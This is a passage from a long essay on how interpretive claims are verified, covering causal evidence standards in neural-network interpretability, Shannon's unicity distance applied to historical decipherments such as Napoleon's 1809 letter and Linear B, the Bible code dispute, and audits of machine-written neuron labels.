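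Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against their three requirements, and none meets all three. They assigned the grades by judgement in a position paper, rather than by testing the methods.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
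| Attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each word | No | No | No |
| Probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Social scientists had a similar argument decades earlier. *Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994) maintained that the same logic of inference underlies good quantitative and good qualitative research. It uses an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which two boys contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement. King, Keohane and Verba accept that nobody would think to look for winks without knowing something about the culture, but once somebody has the idea, evidence can test it. If the movement is a signal, the boy will probably use it again when his friend is looking, and the friend will respond. If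 two interpretations imply exactly the same observations, researchers can't tell which is correct, however much insight they have.

A reviewer in *Contemporary Sociology* objected in 1995 that the book presented standard statistical concepts but failed to extend them to qualitative research. The wink example is indeed incomplete, because a pattern of responses may show that the movement is a signal without showing whether it means "follow me" or "he believed it". Someone could look for consequences of those readings too, but that would take more knowledge of the boys and yield less decisive evidence.

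Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people understand something. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) suggests user studies for claims that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* would judge a machine's explanation by whether scientists who have it can make correct predictions or solve problems they couldn't solve before. This test would catch explanations that merely sound good, but some false explanations would still pass, since sailors navigated successfully for centuries using an astronomy that had the Sun circling the Earth.

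### A separate standard for readings

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued against holding the study of people to a single standard. In his account, an interpretation makes sense of something unclear, such as a text or a social practice. If someone doesn't accept it, the interpreter can only point to other passages or practices. These need interpreting too, so someone who also reads them differently will remain unconvinced. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle.

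Taylor contrasted such readings with "brute data", which can't be questioned by offering another interpretation. Whether a person voted Liberal can be brute data, but a society's understanding of voting or bargaining can't. He concluded that prediction is the wrong test for the interpretive sciences, for three reasons. Outside events keep interfering in human affairs. Small differences between interpretations, which can't be measured exactly, can lead to very different forecasts. Above all, people change how they understand themselves, so describing their future may take concepts that don't exist yet.

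Researchers who accept a separate standard still need ways to tell good interpretations from bad ones. In their 1985 textbook *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba replaced terms such as "validity" and "objectivity" with "credibility" and "confirmability". Their methods included asking the people described whether they recognised the interpretation, and keeping records so that an outsider could follow how the researcher had reached it.

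Taylor's case is much weaker for neural networks than for people. His three reasons against prediction have little force for a network, because it doesn't change unless somebody retrains it, and researchers can isolate it from outside events and read its activations exactly. He also held that a meaning must be a meaning for somebody. He noted that rock formations and snow crystals have patterns, but that without a subject for whom they mean something, the choice between different ways of seeing the pattern is arbitrary. People disagree about whether a whole language model could be such a subject, but hardly anyone would say that a single neuron is one.

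His argument does apply to the words in the labels, such as "deception". People may disagree about whether bluffing is deceptive in a party game where everyone expects it, and no activation can settle that disagreement, because it concerns how people understand games and lies.

Even interpretations of texts can sometimes be tested against new evidence, since a proposed reading of an unknown script may fail on inscriptions found later. Taylor's view is also a poor basis for independent verification. He held that an interpreter is sometimes justified in telling critics that their intuitions are at fault, and admitted that this argument carries weight only with people who already hold the better view. If an author may answer any objection this way, no objection can count against the interpretation. That is a bigger problem when AI systems produce thousands of interpretations than when a few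 scholars debate one.

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) offer a milder alternative in which standards vary with the audience. They call a claim about a model verifiable if its intended audience accepts some method of checking it as adequate. For example, mathematicians may want a proof, while doctors may want a trial. Each explanation consists of a hypothesis, which can be in plain language, and separate evidence for it, which can be technical.

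Researchers can prove some claims about what a part of a model does. In one example from Merry and colleagues, part of a model computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, and the hypothesis is that it creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The slope of the curve is 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero at 50. If β₁ is positive, the slope is negative below that age and positive above it, so the hypothesis is true. Merry and colleagues add that such an explanation can be entirely correct about the model even if the model is wrong about the world.

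The weak point in their definition is that it depends on what the audience accepts. If people are used to accepting a poor method, a claim supported by that method counts as verified. Many interpretability researchers would have accepted the 2020 reading of the cat-and-car neuron on the evidence available.

### Matching evidence to the strength of the claim

Another approach is to require stronger evidence for stronger claims. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) does this with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

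The paper's example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers give a model 200 harmful prompts and that a feature is active on half of them. The model refuses 90 of the 100 prompts on which the feature is active and 20 of the other 100. The chance of refusal is then 90% when the feature is active and 55% overall. In the paper's notation, this is p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is refusal and h is the internal state. This association justifies saying that researchers can predict refusal from the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature helps cause refusals. An earlier part of the network might detect words about weapons and separately cause both the refusal and the feature's activity.

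The researchers can distinguish these possibilities with an intervention. They switch the feature off for all 200 prompts and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)), the chance of refusal when they set the internal state to a chosen value h̃, with the original 55%. If the model still refuses 110 prompts, switching the feature off made no overall difference. If it refuses only 40, the feature influences refusal on these prompts. But this wouldn't show that the feature is the only route to refusal, or that it would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training).

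A counterfactual claim concerns a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a prompt it answered harmfully if the feature had been stronger. The overall fall from 110 refusals to 40 can't settle such a claim, because it could mean that 70 prompts changed from refusal to compliance, or that 75 did and five changed the other way.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, partly because researchers have to specify what else stays fixed. For a single prompt, though, interpretability researchers can rerun the prompt with one activation changed and everything before it the same, whereas doctors cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims such as "this is *the* refusal mechanism" are much harder to verify because they require ruling out other mechanisms. Both kinds of claim are on the top rung of the ladder.

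Joshi and colleagues surveyed 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. They drew the papers from major conferences and journals, workshops and preprint servers, aiming to cover the main methods rather than sample at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims and assigned each two rungs, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted. People defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples. Of the 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

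Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because researchers had changed an activation, seen an effect, and written about "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too high, as when a probe predicted a property and the paper said the model "encodes" it. Papers about circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the cause.

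The total depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Twelve of the 99 claims exceeded their evidence only because of a phrase such as "the circuit" or a conventional verb, and excusing those claims lowers the rate to 47%. The survey's instructions put the verb "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who used a probe and followed the checklist could therefore have had a claim marked two rungs too high.

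Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, rate all 186 claims with the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods, above the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance, and 0.56 for the wording, below it. All seven models agreed on the method's rung for 70% of claims, but on the wording's rung for only 34%. Deciding how much a sentence claims is itself an interpretation, and it was harder for the models than classifying a procedure.

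The share of claims rated as going too far ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 as the rater to 66% with Mistral Large. With Opus 4.5 it was 42% this time, compared with 53.5% in the original, more interactive session. The choice of rater therefore matters at least as much as the sample of papers, for which the 95% interval was 44% to 63%. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the seven models learned from much of the same literature, so they could share the same mistakes.

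The survey is good evidence that strong wording is common in these 50 papers. It does not estimate how many findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to do so. One paper in the sample described its results more strongly than its method supported, yet several groups had independently replicated those results.

Authors could remove some of the guesswork by stating how much they mean to claim. *Interpretive Validity*, a specification last updated in May 2026, requires this. Its example is a language model component that researchers call a "name-mover". In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the component is supposed to help the model continue with "Mary". Calling it a name-mover could mean that the model's performance depends on it, that it carries out a particular copying procedure, or that its function is to work out who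 receives the drink. Removing the component can support the first claim. The second also requires researchers to swap internal states between sentences and check that the output changes as expected from that procedure, and the third requires evidence from other models.

The two schemes differ on what removing a component shows. *Interpretive Validity* accepts removal as evidence that the component is causally necessary. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung and removal on the middle one, so under their scheme removal is not enough to support that claim. Researchers who agree that evidence should match the claim can still disagree about whether it does.

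*Interpretive Validity* also says that no claim may go beyond the weakest type of evidence behind it. Taken literally, this would penalise researchers for adding a weak observation to a strong experiment, though the specification's table allows different kinds of evidence to build on one another. The more useful part of the rule is that authors should check each sentence of their account separately, because one well-supported sentence can make those around it look equally well supported.

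Evidence on the right rung isn't necessarily robust. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a "flip rate" of 0.73 for evidence about circuits across defensible analysis choices, and concludes that researchers should measure the weight of such evidence instead of assuming it.

### The theory inside measurements

Measurements depend on theory too, though all these approaches treat measurement as the secure part of science. A mercury thermometer gives the temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two points will disagree slightly in between, so someone has to decide which to trust before treating either reading as the temperature.

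Kosmos's data analyses involved similar decisions. For three of its seven featured discoveries, the results of preliminary runs depended on how scientists had processed the data. In a study of solar cells, Kosmos had miscalculated a standard measure of performance from the raw readings, so the scientists told it to prefer their own summary table. An expert who reran an analysis on the prepared data would not have tested those decisions.

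A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes tests of whether a language model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On popular versions of these tests, models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. The scores were accurate and repeatable, but they didn't establish that the models could reason from one sentence to the other. Later work found that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on only one, and the scores alone couldn't have shown that either.

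This objection most damages Taylor's position. He thought the natural sciences had met the ideal of checking claims without relying on interpretation. If measurements need interpreting too, then physicists also check interpretations against other interpretations, and they still manage to settle disputes.

The usual reply is that measurement and interpretation differ in degree. Each claim in the table below rests on an assumption that another team could test, but the assumptions get harder to test further down the table. The examples use the denial feature from the small network described earlier.

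| Claim | What it assumes | How another team could test this |
|---|---|---|
| The first neuron's activation is 0.8 | The software does its arithmetic correctly | Run the network on different hardware |
| The denial feature has a strength of 0.5 | The autoencoder's patterns are a sensible way to divide up activations | Train another autoencoder with different settings |
| The feature responds to denials | People can reliably recognise a denial | Have several people sort new sentences |
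| The feature detects deception | People agree on what deception is, and no rival reading fits as well | Have people sort new examples, then try honest denials and lies that deny nothing |

A difference of degree can still be large. The last claim holds only if the arithmetic is right, the autoencoder is reliable, the concept of deception is sound, and there is no good rival explanation. If each condition had a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others, the claim would have a 66% chance of being right (0.9⁴), compared with 90% for the claim about the activation alone. Mercury thermometers also depend on an assumption, but people have had centuries to compare them with instruments that work on other principles. Often, nobody outside the original team has examined the assumptions behind a new label.

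Better instruments can bring some interpretations closer to measurement. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Measurements of flow could likewise answer the question about nucleotides in cold brains. But people could know every activation in the network and still disagree about whether a bluff counts as deception.

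## How decipherments are verified

A decipherment is an interpretive claim because it states what signs mean, but some decipherments are almost as easy to check as a measurement. Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, ended a book of 1653 with two lines of 32 numbers each, and nobody is known to have deciphered them for centuries. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes how an Anthropic model found the rule in 44 minutes. Each number in a line gives the position of a word in the corresponding petition from a series of 32, and the initials of those words spell out the line. The two deciphered lines form a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

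Anyone with the book can check that the rule produces the prayer. Showing that Urquhart used the rule also requires arguing that a wrong rule would almost never produce 64 letters of sensible English.

### How much text fixes a key

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how much text such an argument needs. According to the textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, his ideas first circulated in a 1945 memorandum for a few researchers with security clearances. He published them in 1949.

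A key is what turns the cipher back into plain text, such as a table with a letter for each sign. Key entropy, H(K), measures how many keys are possible. If N keys are equally likely, it is log₂ N bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. A cipher that swaps each of the 26 letters for another has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so its key entropy is 88.4 bits.

Redundancy, D, measures how predictable a language is. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. Each letter of English text carries only about 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess the next letter, such as the u after a q. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. The probability that a random string of n letters makes sense is therefore about 2^(−3.2n).

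Someone who tried every wrong key on a text of n letters would find about 2^(H(K) − nD) readings that make sense by accident. For the letter-swapping cipher, that is 22 million false readings at 20 letters, while at 40 letters the chance of even one is about 1 in 800 billion. The expected number falls to one when nD equals H(K). Shannon called this length the unicity distance:

U = H(K)/D

For a simple substitution cipher in English, about 28 letters of ciphertext are enough that only one key is likely to produce a sensible text. This length, called the unicity distance, is the entropy of the key (88.4 bits) divided by the redundancy of English (3.2 bits per letter). The formula treats the output of a wrong key as random, but a key with only two rare letters swapped produces a text that is nearly right, so a reading can be secure as a whole but doubtful in places.

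If the key is random and as long as the message, its entropy grows as fast as the text does, and no length of text is enough to establish a single reading. The same six cipher letters could mean "attack" with one key and "defend" with another. The Cryptiana blog page *An Imperial Diplomat Resists Updating Ciphers (1646)* (2026) describes a cipher that Blaise de Vigenère, a sixteenth-century French diplomat, designed to have two readings. It also describes a case in which outside evidence made up for a lack of text. A coded paragraph by a French ambassador in 1574 may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Sergey Ryabov found a later letter with the decipherment in its margin and reconstructed the cipher from that.

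### The letter to Marmont

In March 1809, as war with Austria approached, Napoleon ordered his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais to send a coded briefing on the positions of the French and allied armies to Auguste de Marmont, who commanded an isolated French force in Dalmatia. Nobody published a full reading until September 2026, when Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a low-resolution scan of the letter. Geo News (2026) reports that the model ran for about six hours and that Church, who had never tried to break a historical cipher, spent a few evenings on the project.

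The letter has about 1,300 signs, 155 of them distinct, according to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, so the simplest attack, counting how often each sign occurs, fails. If every sign stands for one letter and any assignment is allowed, the key entropy H(K) is at most 155 × 4.7 = 729 bits. With English redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, the unicity distance U is 228 signs, so the text is more than five times the length needed for a unique solution.

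That calculation uses a redundancy figure for English, but the letter is in French. Estimates of redundancy also vary with the text and the method within one language. The exact value hardly matters here, because the letter would be too short only if D were below 729/1,300 = 0.56 bits, which would make French less than a fifth as redundant as English.

The signs are a larger source of uncertainty. Some stand for whole French words, so more keys are possible than the first calculation allows. The signs are also hand-drawn, and somebody has to decide which marks are the same sign. 1news.az's *After 200 years, AI has deciphered Napoleon's military message* reports about 175 signs to be sorted. The table below shows the effect of each change. It assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the last row also lowers the redundancy well below the English figure.

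| Assumptions | H(K) in bits | D in bits | U in signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 signs, each a letter | 729 | 3.2 | 228 |
| 175 signs, each a letter | 823 | 3.2 | 257 |
| 155 signs, each a letter or a word | 2,060 | 3.2 | 644 |
| 175 signs, each a letter or a word | 2,326 | 2.0 | 1,163 |

Even the last row is under 1,300. Keeping D at 3.2 in the third row is cautious, because a random word in the middle of a sentence usually disrupts the meaning even more than a random letter does.

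These sums support the reading as a whole, but a sign that occurs only once gets little support from the rest of the text. Five signs remain ambiguous for this reason, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*.

A partial key that Astra found while searching the web also supports the solution. The historian Daniel Tant had catalogued it, apparently under a misspelled name, and nobody had connected it with this letter. It gives values for 33 signs, which cover about a third of the text. Tant had not chosen those values to suit the letter, so if the key had belonged to another cipher, it would have produced nonsense in hundreds of places.

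Napoleon's order to Eugène of 16 March 1809 also survives, and it sets out what Marmont was to be told. Khaama Press' *AI Deciphers 217-Year-Old Coded Military Letter Ordered by Napoleon* reports that the decoded text closely matches the order. A model with web access could have read the order before finishing the decipherment, so this was not a blind test. But even a model that knew roughly what the letter contained could not easily get that content from a wrong key, because each sign has to keep the same value everywhere it appears.

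Church published his transcription, tables and scripts. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a well-known list of unsolved historical ciphers, reviewed the solution and marked the letter as solved. Church told Live Science that verifying solutions is far harder than generating them.

The key establishes what Eugène wrote, but not whether it was true or why he wrote it. The historian Zack White points out that Napoleon had 60,000 fewer troops available than the letter claims. The letter also describes Russian forces as marching against Austria, though Napoleon later doubted that Russia would join the war. Khaama Press concludes that the letter was partly meant to raise an isolated commander's confidence. This interpretation of Eugène's and Napoleon's motives is plausible, but historians will have to argue for it from other documents.

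Success on a letter whose contents are largely known shows that Astra can do such work. Michael Rowe, a historian at King's College London, suggests that it should also make people trust the same method on letters whose contents are unknown. But a method that succeeds with five times the necessary text may still produce a fluent but false reading of a very short letter, so researchers need to calculate whether there is enough text for each new solution.

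### Checking the other solutions of 2026

Tomokiyo told AFP in October that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'*, which carries the interview, adds that the remaining hard cases have less relevant data. A small community of volunteers does much of the checking. This has been workable so far because applying a proposed key takes much less effort than finding one.

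One of the September solutions had hardly any freedom in its choice of key. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) presents a German message of 27 November 1918 about a British cruiser reaching Sevastopol. The cipher turned each letter into two symbols and then shuffled the symbols, so the message's 170 symbols hold 85 letters. Astra used a German keyword already recorded in a book on the period's ciphers. Choosing one of, say, 100 recorded keys adds only 6.6 bits of entropy, which three letters of text would outweigh.

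The log of HMS Canterbury confirms that the ship arrived on 24 November and that an allied squadron followed on the 26th. The first digit of "24" is garbled in the message, so that digit has to come from the log, which therefore can't confirm it. It is also unclear why the message used a key that supposedly came into force on 9 December. Origo's *Mesterséges intelligencia dekódolt egy első világháborús katonai üzenetet* (2026) cautioned that the solution lacked full, reproducible documentation and an independent cryptographic check. But prinz names the key and explains the steps, so a patient reader could carry out that check.

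Another worry about Urquhart's prayer is that an AI system can try far more rules than a person can, and one of them might work by luck. Under the formula, a search through a billion rules adds 30 bits to the key entropy. About ten more letters of text make up for that, and the prayer has 64 letters.

Jaff also reports a solution to a longer cipher by Urquhart, in which each of 285 numbers points to a word on the corresponding page of a 1652 book. Of 275 readable positions, 231 fit exactly and the other 44 are off by one to three words. The model attributed the misses to hyphens and other quirks of transcription, which may well be right. But allowing a shift of up to three words in either direction gives a choice of up to seven letters, or 2.8 bits of freedom, while a letter of English provides only 3.2 bits of evidence. The 44 inexact matches therefore add almost no support for the reading,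 but the 231 exact ones provide plenty of evidence.

Nine letters in the middle come out as CONERTHTO, which the model's output marked as unreadable. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security (2026) suggested that "Conerth" was a variant spelling of a prominent family's name. That may be right, but seven letters provide about 22 bits of evidence, and a free choice among a million names and spellings would cancel 20 of them, leaving only about 2.

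Another commenter there compared the hardest stretch with scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and got the same nine letters, so they don't come from an error in the modern transcription. In November David Oranchak, who had helped solve one of the Zodiac killer's ciphers in 2020, went through both Urquhart solutions and found they appeared correct.

The origin of the shorter cipher is less clear. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka yüzyılların sırrını 44 dakikada çözdü!* reports an objection that the British Library's 1653 copy does not contain the two lines of numbers. A commenter on Schneier on Security says that a copy in the National Library of Scotland does, but Oranchak could trace them back only to an 1834 edition. The decipherment would still be right if someone other than Urquhart added the lines, but the usual attribution to him would be wrong.

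These successes are not a random sample, because Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. Attempts to solve such ciphers can create a lot of work for others. Jim Sanborn's sculpture Kryptos, at CIA headquarters, includes a 97-letter passage known as K4. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) reports that amateurs were sending him chatbot solutions they were certain were right. The claims eventually numbered in the tens of thousands, according to Cryptiana, and Sanborn began to charge $50 for each.

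According to Scientific American, a claimed solution to K4 has to show how the text follows from the cipher. This rule makes fluent guesses easy to exclude, because a chatbot can write any number of 97-letter messages but can't easily supply a simple key that produces one. In 2025 two writers found the true text among the papers of K4's author, Sanborn, but they didn't find the encryption method, so they still had no decipherment.

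### Sealed translations and an unseen tablet

In the 1850s, nobody could calculate how much Assyrian cuneiform text was needed to rule out a wrong decipherment (its unicity distance). A single sign could stand for several syllables or for a whole word, and sceptics suspected that translators were choosing whichever value suited them. In 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I and proposed comparing it with other scholars' translations. The society asked Henry Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Julius Oppert to translate the same text separately, and a committee opened all four translations at the same time.

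The four versions agreed closely on the general sense and often on the wording, and those of Rawlinson and Hincks, the most experienced translators, were closest to each other. This agreement showed that the rules left a competent reader little choice, since four people free to choose the sign values would have produced four different stories. But the translators had read one another's earlier work and could have shared its mistakes, so the case for the rules themselves depended more on the fact that the rules produced a coherent history from hundreds of lines.

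Something similar happened by chance in 2025, after Ruth Selman posted a coded English letter sent from the French court in 1670 as a challenge. Matthew Brown, working alone, and a team that included Tomokiyo each sent in a solution. Language Hat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered* quotes Selman's account, in which the decoded court gossip also matched a report the Venetian ambassador wrote the same day.

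In 1952 Michael Ventris, a British architect, announced that Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, recorded an early form of Greek. He had worked out sound values for most of its syllable signs by studying how they combined. But his spelling rules were loose. Scribes left out consonants at the ends of syllables, so *pa-te* could be *pater*, "father", or *pantes*, "all". A critic could reasonably object that such rules would let a determined reader find Greek in any text.

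The best evidence for Ventris's decipherment came from a tablet he had not used. The archaeologist Carl Blegen excavated it at Pylos in 1952 and tried Ventris's sign values on it in 1953, after it had been cleaned. Next to a drawing of three-legged cauldrons, the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods". Next to drawings of cups, the words for three-handled, four-handled and handleless each matched the cup shown. Blegen wrote to Ventris to ask whether coincidence was excluded.

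A rough calculation suggests that a chance match is unlikely. With 60 possible syllables, there are about 13 million sequences of four. If as many as 100 of those could pass as a Greek word for the vessel, the chance of getting one by luck is about 1 in 130,000, even without counting the cups. The tablet could not remove the ambiguity of *pa-te*, and a short word without a drawing beside it can still be hard to identify. But loose spelling rules cannot explain why the number of handles given in each word matches the number in the picture.

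### The Bible code

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published a paper in *Statistical Science* about hidden words in the Hebrew text of Genesis. They looked for words by starting at some letter and taking every nth letter from there, for any n. Such words are easy to find. Genesis has about 78,000 letters, which contain roughly 1.5 billion evenly spaced sequences of five. A 22-letter alphabet allows about 5.2 million five-letter strings, so each should appear about 300 times on average.

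Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg knew this and made a more careful claim. For a list of famous rabbis who lived long after Genesis was written, they measured how close each name lay in the text to the date of that rabbi's birth or death. The matching pairs were closer together than almost all random pairings of names and dates, with a significance level of 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000.

Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai replied in the same journal in 1999. A medieval rabbi may have several names, titles and spellings, and a Hebrew date can take more than one form, so somebody had to choose which to include. McKay and colleagues obtained a similarly strong result for a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* by making different but comparable choices. They also ran many new experiments on Genesis and did not find the effect in any of them.

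Sixteen yes-or-no decisions about which names to include produce 65,536 versions of the list, enough that about one should reach a significance level of 0.000016 by chance. Because the versions overlap, somewhat more than 16 decisions would be needed, but the list offered far more. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg denied having fitted the list to the result. The objection holds without proof that they did, because the choices were available and readers could not tell how many had been open when the list was made. Researchers who study neural networks face a milder version of this problem when they choose how to analyse activations.

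### Conditions for a checkable reading

Three conditions follow from Shannon's formula. The key must stay fixed, because a key that can change wherever it doesn't fit the text has unlimited entropy. The text must be long compared with the key. The solver must also make few free choices, counting those tried and abandoned, because each choice in effect lengthens the key. When nobody can count the choices, as with Ventris's spelling rules, readers need evidence that wasn't used to reach the solution, such as the Pylos tablet.

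A label for a feature in a neural network can meet these conditions if it predicts, for every new text, whether the feature will be active. If a ten-word label carries about 100 bits, and each text tests one yes-or-no prediction worth at most one bit, it takes at least 100 texts to single the label out. Unlike a wrong cipher key, which usually produces nonsense at once, a wrong label can predict correctly nearly all the time. For example, "deception" would do so for the denial feature if every lie in the test were a denial.

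## Testing machine-written labels for parts of a neural network

Language models now write most labels for neurons and features, and other language models score them. A single sparse autoencoder often produces tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label and score by hand. A good score means the label helps predict when a feature is active on the texts tested. It is much weaker evidence that the network learned the concept in the label, because labels for untrained networks can score about as well.

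### How the pipeline works

Researchers run a large collection of texts through the network and record one neuron's activation at every token, which is a word or part of a word. They keep the texts on which the neuron was most active. A second language model, the "explainer", receives the tokens from these texts with their activations and writes a short description, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. The same steps work for a feature.

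Machine-written labels can be as short as one word. On the website Neuronpedia, one of about 65,000 features from a layer of the language model Qwen3-32B has the label "clamping", which a small Google model wrote. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether the feature responds to carpenters' tools, to code that keeps a number within limits, or to both.

To score a label, researchers give it to a language model that hasn't seen the activations and ask it to predict them. In simulation scoring, the model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the actual ones a:

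r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "I never took the money" are 0, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The simulator predicts 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 from the label "denials". The score is 0.60/√(0.46 × 0.80) = 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The label "the word *never*" would lead to the same predictions and therefore the same score.

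Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that take less. In detection, a judge model reads the label and some whole texts, and says which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the judge says whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

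Suppose a judge sees 50 texts that activate a neuron and 50 that don't. It decides that the label fits 45 of the activating texts and 20 of the others. It has therefore classified 90% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The even split can make a label look more useful than it would be on ordinary text. If the neuron is active on only 1% of texts, 100 out of 10,000 texts activate it, and the judge accepts 90 of those. It also accepts 40% of the other 9,900, which is 3,960. Only about 2% of the texts it accepts would activate the neuron.

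### OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL and the first audit

Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 labels (0.6%) scored at least 0.8. OpenAI called the labels imperfect in its announcement, and team member Leo Gao noticed during the project that they were too broad.

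Even these labels did poorly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit by Jing Huang and colleagues. They picked 300 of the 1,700 at random. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of these words and phrases. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and the label covered only 50% of those. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

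The two percentages are called precision and recall, and the F1 score, a common way to combine them, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired neurons with labels at random, F1 was zero. The labels therefore contained information, but someone who relied on one to predict a neuron's activity would often be wrong. GPT-4's scores for the labels were barely correlated with how well the labels did in the audit (a correlation of 0.1). This may somewhat understate how informative the scores are, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to lower the correlation.

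The scores were high because GPT-4 was tested on only ten excerpts for each score, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". An excerpt containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 1 in 2,000, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues found such mistakes because they wrote sentences for everything a label covered.

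Huang and colleagues also used interventions to test whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their labels suggested. Their example is the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with 2024. Suppose someone runs the prompt again, but sets a neuron labelled "years" to the value it takes when the prompt says 2000. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to 2001. They made similar swaps in tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. These tasks dealt with numbers, verbs, times and places, and about 80,000 of the labels fell under those concepts. The swaps had little or none of the expected effect.

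Despite that result, the labels may correctly describe when the neurons are active. The model may also store a country's name across many other neurons, in which case changing a few would have little effect. But finding the neurons whose labels mention places would do little to help somebody edit a model's information about places.

### Cheaper labels and harder tests

The cost of labelling has since fallen sharply. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That is less than a tenth of a cent per label. A person who spent five minutes checking each label would need more than 60 years of full-time work to check them all.

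Some newer methods use part of these savings to produce better labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single label for a neuron with several uses will be too vague to predict anything well. It uses agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, to revise the labels based on how well those labels match the neuron's activations.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test labels for neurons in image-recognition networks. The researchers sort the images that most activate a neuron into groups, label each group, use an image generator to make new pictures from each label, and measure how often the neuron responds strongly to them. For one neuron with two candidate labels, pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time and pictures of "small round beards" only 26%, so the second label is probably wrong.

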